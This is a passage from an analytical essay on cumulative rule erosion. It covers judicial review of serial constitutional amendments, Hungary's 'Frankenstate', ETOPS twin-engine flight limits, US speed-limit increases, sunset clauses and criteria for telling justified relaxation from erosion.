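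The second extension would also have had a different effect from the first, because a president who stayed for twelve years could have influenced appointments to many of the bodies meant to check presidential power. The constitution had set their terms on the assumption that presidents would leave sooner. However, the Court could have blocked the amendment without cumulative reasoning, because it also found serious procedural faults, including in the financing of the campaign for a referendum on the third term.

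Israel's Supreme Court used the idea more explicitly in 2017. The country's basic laws, which serve as its constitution, required an annual budget, but the Knesset had five times in a row passed a temporary amendment allowing a two-year budget. Justice Hanan Meltzer wrote that "Quantity has become quality." The Knesset had repeated one exception, much as NASA did when it waived its launch constraint six times in a row, rather than making a series of different changes. The Court left the fifth amendment in force but warned that it would not accept another.

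In 1970 three judges on Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar argument in dissent. The majority upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without the usual recourse to the courts. It read the constitution's ban on certain amendments as forbidding only the fundamental abandonment of core principles. The dissenters thought the ban also protected those principles from a "gradual process of disintegration". However, they were judging a single amendment and did not assess the combined effect of several.

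Other courts have considered the size of each change separately. In California, voters can amend the state constitution through an initiative but can't use one to revise its basic plan of government. According to SCOCAblog's *The basic structure analysis for initiative amendments*, the state's Supreme Court has only once struck down an initiative for changing that plan too deeply. The measure would have made California's courts follow federal law when interpreting certain constitutional rights. Because the test applies to one initiative at a time, a campaign could try to pass a large revision in pieces.

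Kenya's courts had an easier job than courts judging changes spread over ten years, because the president's supporters put at least 74 constitutional changes into one package. Two lower courts struck the package down under the basic structure doctrine. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their use of the doctrine but still stopped the package on other grounds.

Cumulative review therefore remains mainly a scholarly proposal. Rulings in Colombia and Israel provide some support for it, but neither court adopted a general method for judging the combined effect of different amendments. In a later Israeli case, about an amendment that let two party leaders take turns as prime minister, a campaign group argued that the Court should judge the accumulated effect of several changes. The Court dismissed the case in 2021.

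### Hungary's system of borrowed rules

A series of changes can also be dangerous because of how the rules work together. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, used the term "Frankenstate" in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) for a government that stitches together reasonable rules from different places into something monstrous.

Scheppele's main example is Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. Scheppele explains in *Hungary and the End of Politics*, published in The Nation, that the new election system combined German rules for drawing districts, British winner-takes-all contests within them and a widely used formula for sharing out party-list seats. When critics objected to a rule, the government's spokespeople named a respectable country that had the same rule. In 2014 Fidesz won 45% of the vote and again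 took two-thirds of the seats.

Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* shows why copying a German rule could have a different effect in Hungary. German law allowed the size of electoral districts to vary by up to 25%. Uneven districts can favour one party, but Germany also elected half its members from party lists and used those seats to restore proportionality. Hungary adopted the 25% limit without the full correction.

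Suppose a parliament has 20 seats, ten from districts and ten from lists, and a party with 45% of the vote wins seven districts. If the list seats must make the total proportional, the party gets two of them and has nine seats in total. If the list seats are shared out separately, it gets four or five and has a majority. If unevenly drawn districts then let the party win an eighth, its total rises by one under the second system but stays at nine under the first.

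The Hungarian government's defence compared each rule with a foreign one and could choose a different country every time, much as the maker of the ASR XL hip matched the implant's features to different earlier devices. This was neither a stepwise check nor a baseline check. To be useful, the defence would have had to compare how easily voters could remove the government before and after the changes.

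Hungary is better evidence of how different measures combine than of slow change. Fidesz passed a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, about a year after taking office. It also relied on ordinary laws and appointments, so a court that considered only the combined effect of constitutional amendments would have missed part of the overall change.

### Which step to strike down

Roznai argues that the court should judge the latest amendment in light of the earlier ones. This is practical because courts normally decide the case they have, but it makes the result depend on the order in which a government passes the amendments.

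Suppose a government wants to control the constitutional court. One amendment lowers the judges' retirement age, which creates vacancies. Another lets a simple majority in parliament fill vacancies, which previously required the opposition's agreement. Many democracies have one of these rules, but together they let the government replace most of the court at once. A court that judges the amendments as a series strikes down whichever comes second. If that is the appointment rule, the opposition keeps its say over the next judges. If it is the lower retirement age, the government can still fill every later vacancy alone. A government that expects this will start with the amendment it most wants to keep.

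Under air pollution law, regulators can similarly refuse the fourth plant in an area after approving a dirtier first one. Treating constitutional amendments this way seems fairer when the same government passed the whole series. When governments change, a court may strike down a new government's modest amendment because of amendments its opponents passed years earlier.

Striking down only the last step also leaves the others in place. After the 2010 ruling, Colombian presidents could still serve two terms, until Congress restored the one-term limit in 2015. A court that thinks the earlier steps did too much damage may want to strike down the whole series, but people will have relied on them. If the Colombian Court had also annulled the amendment it upheld in 2005, it would have cast doubt on the legality of a presidential term that was nearly over. Colombian law also requires people to challenge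 an amendment within a year, so the early steps can usually no longer be challenged by the time a pattern appears.

Israel's warning avoids some of these difficulties because the Knesset knew where the limit was before anyone relied on the next amendment, and budgets already in use weren't disturbed. Its weakness is that the fifth exception survived too. A warning works best when the next step will resemble the last one. It would be much harder to write one for a government that changes the electoral law one year and the courts the next.

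### How judges define the core

A court must decide what a constitution's core is before it can measure how much of that core has gone. Roznai argues in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that the people hold the original power to make a constitution and delegate a limited power to amend it, as a homeowner might let a trustee renovate a house but not demolish it. In his view, judges should read the constitution as a connected structure and find the principles that support the rest. If the text lists provisions that nobody may amend, the list is evidence of the core but doesn't have to be complete.

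*On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability* (2017), a review of Roznai's book, doubts that every constitution has a coherent core. Many are compromises between groups that wanted different things. India's basic structure doctrine grew out of a conflict over property, but the constitution's property clauses were themselves a compromise between socialists and economic liberals. Parliament removed property from the list of fundamental rights in 1978, yet the doctrine survived. The review also questions whether the founders' intentions still bind a population that has since changed.

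As a partial answer, Dixon and Landau suggest consulting the experience of other democracies. If nearly all of them have independent courts, judges have a reason beyond their own preferences to treat such courts as essential. Hungary shows how a government can abuse such comparisons, so Dixon and Landau want courts to examine how rules interact instead of comparing them one by one.

### Whether judges get too much power

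A legislature can normally answer a court ruling by amending the constitution, but a court that can also strike down the amendment has the final say. In *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, Tommasini (2024) estimates that about two-thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves that power. Many of the others extended their power beyond what the constitution's text seems to allow.

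Tommasini studied how courts in India, Colombia and Malaysia claimed the power to reject constitutional amendments without provoking a successful backlash. They announced it in minor cases, in cases they let the government win, or when political competition made retaliation risky. This timing helps explain how the doctrine survived but doesn't make it more legitimate. Cumulative review would widen the power further, because judges could reject an amendment that they would have accepted from a government with a different history.

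Roznai replies that the people can still adopt a new constitution, so judges restrain only the delegates. The 2017 review objects that there is no legal procedure for calling on the people to do this, which makes the freedom rather theoretical. Roznai also thinks courts should give more leeway to amendments that involve the public directly, such as through a referendum. Since populist governments hold referendums too, Roznai and Hostovsky Brandes want judges to examine how deep and inclusive the process was.

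Elected politicians can sometimes reverse a bad series of amendments without a court. The 1976 amendment in India also let Parliament pass laws against "anti-national activity" that overrode several fundamental rights. *Assessing Constitutional Amendments* records that a later amendment repealed that provision. But voters must first remove the government, which is harder if the earlier amendments changed the election rules.

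The court may also lose its powers partway through the series. In 2012 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a package that Fidesz had declared to be part of the constitution. In 2013 Fidesz wrote many of the same rules into the constitution itself and limited the Court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. The Court accepted that limit. Roznai and Hostovsky Brandes want especially strict scrutiny of any amendment that affects judicial independence, even an early one, because a court that waits for later amendments may no longer have the power to strike them down.

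Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, and the limit now protects the new government. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that parliament passed an amendment in July to remove the president, regarded as an Orbán loyalist. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) reports that in August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to this and other measures, including an age limit for its own sitting judges. The majority said the Court could review only procedure. Dissenting judges relied on the Court's 2012 ruling against Fidesz to argue for reviewing the new parliamentary majority's amendments.

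A cumulative test would not have settled the dispute, because the judges would first have had to choose which constitution to use as the baseline. The new amendments look like a rapid series of attacks on existing institutions when compared with the 2011 constitution, but some of them may look like repairs when compared with the constitution that Fidesz replaced. Removing a president in mid-term is a drastic step by either standard.

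## Gradual relaxations that were justified

Some long series of relaxations repair flawed rules, and a limit that blocked them would do harm. The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) gave the classic argument for changing policy in small steps in *The science of "muddling" through*. In Lindblom's example, an administrator setting inflation policy comprehensively would have to rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market. Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. In practice, administrators compare a few options that differ slightly from the current policy, try one, and compare again.

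People sometimes recommend relaxing a safety rule in small steps so that officials can check the results of each one. The effects of a large change are hard to predict, but a small step usually resembles earlier ones whose results are known. Each step also tests the prediction behind it, and officials can correct a small mistake before it does much damage.

The argument works only if officials can see the effects of a step, any harm appears before the next step, and they can still reverse it. Suppose a warehouse's new speed cap causes one serious collision every four years on average, and the board raises the cap every year. The board will typically have raised the cap several more times before it learns that the first increase was a mistake.

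Lindblom also believed, as *Assessing incrementalism* recounts, that every important interest or value has a watchdog to speak up for it when the administrator ignores it. That is optimistic for safety rules, which often protect people who don't follow changes to them.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

The rules on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport meet Lindblom's conditions unusually well. In 1953 American regulators barred airliners with fewer than four engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. DeSantis (2013) reports in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* that piston engines then failed about once every 4,000 hours. A twin therefore lost an engine about every 2,000 hours, and the other engine had a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing within the next hour. Both would fail about once in 8 million flight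 hours. In a fleet of 200 such aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, a double failure would happen about once every 16 years.

Jet engines were much more reliable. In 1977 the FAA let some twin-engine aircraft over the Caribbean, where the weather was mild and airports were plentiful, fly up to 75 minutes from an airport. But when Boeing asked for more time in the early 1980s, the agency's head, Lynn Helms, replied it would be "a cold day in hell" before twins flew long routes over water. He worried less about the engines than about the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems they power, which a single engine might have to run while also keeping the aircraft up. Boeing added another generator to its 767 and proposed cargo fire suppression that would last a whole diversion, which reportedly won Helms over.

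In 1985 the FAA introduced a scheme now called ETOPS (extended operations), which let approved twin-engine aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the evidence required for approval. An aircraft and engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, with no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. Engineers had to find the causes of the shutdowns and list corrections, and the airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft.

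In 1988 the FAA allowed twin-engine aircraft to fly up to 180 minutes from a suitable airport if their airframe-engine combination had no more than 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. The airline normally had to spend a year flying under the 120-minute limit first. In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. Since 2007 it has granted longer limits to aircraft with a shutdown rate of 0.01 or less. AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever* lists approvals of 330 minutes for the Boeing 777 in 2011 and up to 370 minutes for the Airbus A350 in 2014.

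Multiplying the shutdown rate by the length of the longest diversion gives the chance that the second engine also fails on the way to an airport:

| Limit | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (1953) | 0.25 (average for piston engines) | 1 in 4,000 |
| 120 minutes (1985) | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes (1988) | 0.02 | 1 in 16,700 |
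| 370 minutes (2014) | 0.01 | 1 in 16,200 |

The limit has grown to more than six times the original 60 minutes, but the danger it was meant to control has fallen by about three-quarters from its own baseline. If regulators had capped the total increase at, say, 50% of the original limit, they would have blocked these relaxations.

The calculation assumes that the second engine is no more likely to fail than usual. In 2018 the FAA learned that this was wrong for some Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines on the Boeing 787. At high thrust, air flowing through the engine could make certain compressor blades vibrate until they cracked. When one engine stops, pilots run the other at high thrust, so a long diversion might make it fail too. According to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018), the agency cut the limit for these aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Nine days later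 the FAA tightened the details, giving operators four days to update their flight manuals, without the usual wait for public comments. A further directive from the FAA (2019) restricted 787-8s with other versions of the engine.

### How good the safety record is

DeSantis concludes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger that ETOPS was meant to address. That judgement dates from 2013, draws partly on Boeing's material, and sets aside crashes with other causes, such as Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The shutdown rates are better evidence. Before ETOPS, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower, even though ETOPS flights had grown from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004.

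The longest diversion DeSantis describes came close to the limit. In March 2003, the crew of a United Airlines 777 shut down an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other, against headwinds, before landing safely in Hawaii.

ETOPS also made some rules stricter. Airlines began to use its maintenance methods on other aircraft because engine shutdowns were expensive, and in 2007 the FAA extended parts of the scheme to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. Before then, many Boeing 747s had been crossing oceans with only 90 minutes of fire suppression. In 2001, a twin-engine aircraft with an unnoticed fuel leak had to glide to an airport in the eastern Atlantic. Extra engines would not have helped, and the FAA later required low-fuel alerts on newly designed aircraft.

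The process had faults. According to a 1987 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report commissioned by the FAA, nobody had clearly stated how the agency was assessing risk. The report also noted that the limits assumed still air. Strong headwinds could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, but the fire suppression was designed to last only a few minutes beyond the nominal time. The FAA resisted releasing the report for a year. A more basic objection, quoted in *Continuing the Etops Debate A Philosophy of Safety Overview* (1990), is that the failure of one engine should not by itself put an aircraft into emergency conditions.

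The boldest step departed from Lindblom's method by using tests in place of experience. Boeing wanted its new 777 to have 180-minute approval from its first day in service, so it ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine. The FAA agreed in 1995, but European regulators offered only 120 minutes until the engines had accumulated more hours. United voluntarily stayed within 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots. The 777 did well, though one successful aircraft is weak evidence that tests can always replace experience.

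### American speed limits

American states have also raised their speed limits in steps, but without any comparable demand for evidence. Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 mph (89 km/h) in 1974, let states raise it to 65 on some rural interstates in 1987, and repealed it in 1995. By April 2019, 41 states had limits of 70 mph or more, and Texas allowed 85 on some roads, according to *Speed limit increases are tied to 37,000 deaths over 25 years* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

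Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, estimated how many deaths the increases had caused. Farmer, who works for the institute, modelled deaths per mile travelled for each state and year from 1993 to 2017. After adjusting for the long-term trend, unemployment, the proportion of young people and seat belt use, Farmer tested whether the death rate was linked to the state's highest speed limit.

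Each 5 mph increase in the maximum speed limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 11.5%) and 2.8% more on other roads (0.9 to 4.7%). The effects multiply, so the model would predict about 28% more deaths on interstates and freeways in a state that raised its limit from 65 to 80 mph in three steps. Farmer then used the model to estimate how many people would have died if every state had kept its 1993 maximum. The actual total over the 25 years was 36,760 higher than that estimate, a difference equal to 3.8% of all road deaths in the period.

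That number is much less certain than it looks. Of the 36,760 deaths, 23,122 were on roads other than interstates and freeways, where the state's maximum often doesn't apply. The study doesn't show that people who get used to driving at 75 drive faster everywhere, though they may well do so. If the true effect on these other roads is at the bottom of Farmer's range, the number of deaths attributed to it falls to roughly 7,400. An earlier version of the estimate, *Relationship of traffic fatality rates to maximum state speed limits*, attributed 33,000 deaths to the increases up to 2013, but the yearly figures in Farmer's update give about 29,200 for the same period.

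Farmer also lacked consistent data on road improvements, safety campaigns and changes in driving laws, any of which could differ between states that raised their limits a lot and those that didn't. Some earlier researchers disagreed about the effect of the 1987 increase. One team found that the rise in deaths disappeared after a year, and another argued that police had moved to more dangerous roads, which lowered the overall death rate. Still, several other studies found more deaths after both the 1987 and 1995 changes, and faster crashes are more violent. Higher limits do seem to increase deaths, though Farmer's total could be off by a factor of two.

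A single state could hardly have learned this from its own experience. If 100 people a year died on its interstates and freeways, raising the limit by 5 mph would add eight or nine deaths, but chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about ten in either direction. The legislature would see nothing alarming and would raise the limit again. Lindblom's method fails here, even though every crash is public, because the effect of each step is smaller than the random variation.

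The higher limits may still have been justified. Driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves up to 6.6 minutes per 100 miles, and voters may accept some risk for that. But each further 5 mph increase saves less time, and going from 75 to 80 saves only 5 minutes. In Farmer's model, the proportional increase in deaths does not shrink in the same way. Supporters often argue that a higher limit only matches the law to how people already drive. IIHS replies that drivers then go even faster, in which case supporters could make the same argument for the next increase.

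### When the original rule was the problem

The 55 mph limit is an awkward baseline for judging later increases because Congress adopted it in 1974 to save fuel during an oil embargo. Most states had allowed 70 or 75 by the 1960s, so a limit of 75 is a large relaxation from 1974 but may be no relaxation from 1965. The 55 mph limit also saved an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 lives in its first year, so a rule can be worth keeping for reasons that played no part in its adoption.

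In a similar case in aviation, a United Nations agency had recommended a limit of 90 minutes at normal speed, while the American rule set 60 minutes. In 1983 the agency's own study group described its recommendation as "only guidance material without any rationale to back it up." Comparing later rules with a limit that had no rationale shows how far they have moved, but not whether they have become less safe. Karnofsky's defence of revising Anthropic's policy rests partly on the same point.

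Rules can also become too strict through small additions. In *Regulatory Improvement Commission* (2013), Michael Mandel and Diana Carew of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compare regulations to pebbles in a stream, where one makes no difference but enough of them can dam the flow. Regulators usually assess each new rule separately, and few people have a reason to remove old ones.

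Accumulated precautions could harm the warehouse as easily as a rising speed cap. Suppose that after various minor incidents the board adds 20 precautions, such as a longer pause at corners and a second check of the brakes, and each makes deliveries take 3% longer. Together they make deliveries take about 81% longer, though no single precaution seemed to add much delay. If the board later drops eight of them, a running total records eight relaxations, but a baseline check shows that the rules are still stricter than the original.

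The board can't use the argument to decide which eight to drop. Some precautions may be useless while others may be the only thing preventing a serious injury, and their total cost doesn't show which are which. Two precautions may also back each other up, like the guard switch and light beam on the press. Mandel and Carew propose an independent commission that would assemble a package of outdated rules for Congress to accept or reject as a whole. A package suits this problem because reviewers can examine the effect of removing several rules together.

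### Changing the baseline in the open

If the original rule was a mistake, the board needs a way to replace the baseline without letting every amendment do so. One approach is to reset the baseline through a separate decision, made when no pending request depends on the result. A nine-member warehouse board might require five votes for an ordinary amendment within the cumulative limit, but seven to reset the baseline.

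Before voting, the board would publish a comparison of the original cap, the current cap and the proposed baseline, with the stopping distance and collision energy at each. It would include the original cap in every later comparison. Otherwise, a series of resets could hide the total change, just as a series of amendments could.

A higher threshold for relaxing rules could let three members keep a mistaken limit in place forever. If the board can tighten rules with five votes but needs seven to undo the tightening, small restrictions will also tend to accumulate. Periodic readoption can help with both problems because the board must defend the old rule as well as the proposed one.

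Experience suggests that expiry dates, or *sunset clauses*, are more reliable at setting a deadline than at ensuring a review. In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general sunset law, which closes agencies unless the legislature renews them. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took so much work. Texas, which has a standing commission with its own staff to do the reviews, has abolished or merged dozens of agencies.

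Legislators often renew temporary powers with little change. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. A later deadline, in 2015, helped end the government's bulk collection of phone records, but Edward Snowden had exposed the programme two years earlier. Britain's temporary terrorism provisions of 1974 lasted in successive versions for more than 25 years.

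If a protective rule has an expiry date, the protection can end without a vote to repeal it. This happened in 2004, when Congress didn't renew a ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons". A safety board should therefore put the expiry date on the relaxation. If the board allows 1.2 m/s for two years and then does nothing, the speed cap goes back to 1.0 m/s, which gives the operator a reason to collect evidence for renewal. The baseline should also come up for readoption on a schedule, but stay in force until the board replaces it.

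### Telling learning from erosion

ETOPS and the speed limits both moved a long way in small steps, so the size and number of the steps can't distinguish a rule that officials are correcting from one that is wearing away. These questions do better:

- Did somebody collect new evidence about the danger before this step?
- Could that evidence have stopped it?
- Does the new limit still control the original danger, measured in the same way?
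- Have officials ever reversed a step, or could they do so quickly?

Relaxing a safety rule requires evidence about the danger it guards against, not just evidence that the rule is inconvenient. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, it had evidence that the deadline made its teams rush. That was a reason to change something, but it didn't show how much a model's capabilities might grow in the extra three months.

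A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems if the feared event is rare. Before Challenger, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. Even if each launch had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would be about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. The FAA could use engine shutdowns as evidence instead of waiting for crashes, because shutdowns are far more common and give warning of crashes. It also required engineers to explain each shutdown and fix the cause. NASA's reviewers had warnings too, but they kept finding new explanations for the O-ring damage as it got worse.

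The second question identifies reviews whose result was never in doubt. Before the 777, two engine makers had proposed skipping the usual service experience, and both proposals failed when the engines fell short of expectations. NASA, by contrast, kept waiving its own launch constraint. If a board has approved every request it received, an outsider should ask what evidence would have led it to refuse.

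Reversing a relaxation takes some judgement, because an automatic rule can react to bad luck. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single engine shutdown in that year gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is above the limit of 0.01. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's approval just because its rate is high. It looks for a common cause, and if it finds one that the airline hasn't fixed, it can shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval.

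A board can pass all four tests and still be wrong if the applicant supplies the evidence. Boeing provided much of the data on its own aircraft and stood to gain from approval. But pilots' unions and rival manufacturers questioned the data in public, and the rivals had a commercial interest in finding mistakes. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, warned in 1984 that economic gain could never justify extending the limit too early. ETOPS had the watchdogs that Lindblom assumed would exist, but a safety board that regularly hears only from the operator would have to appoint one.
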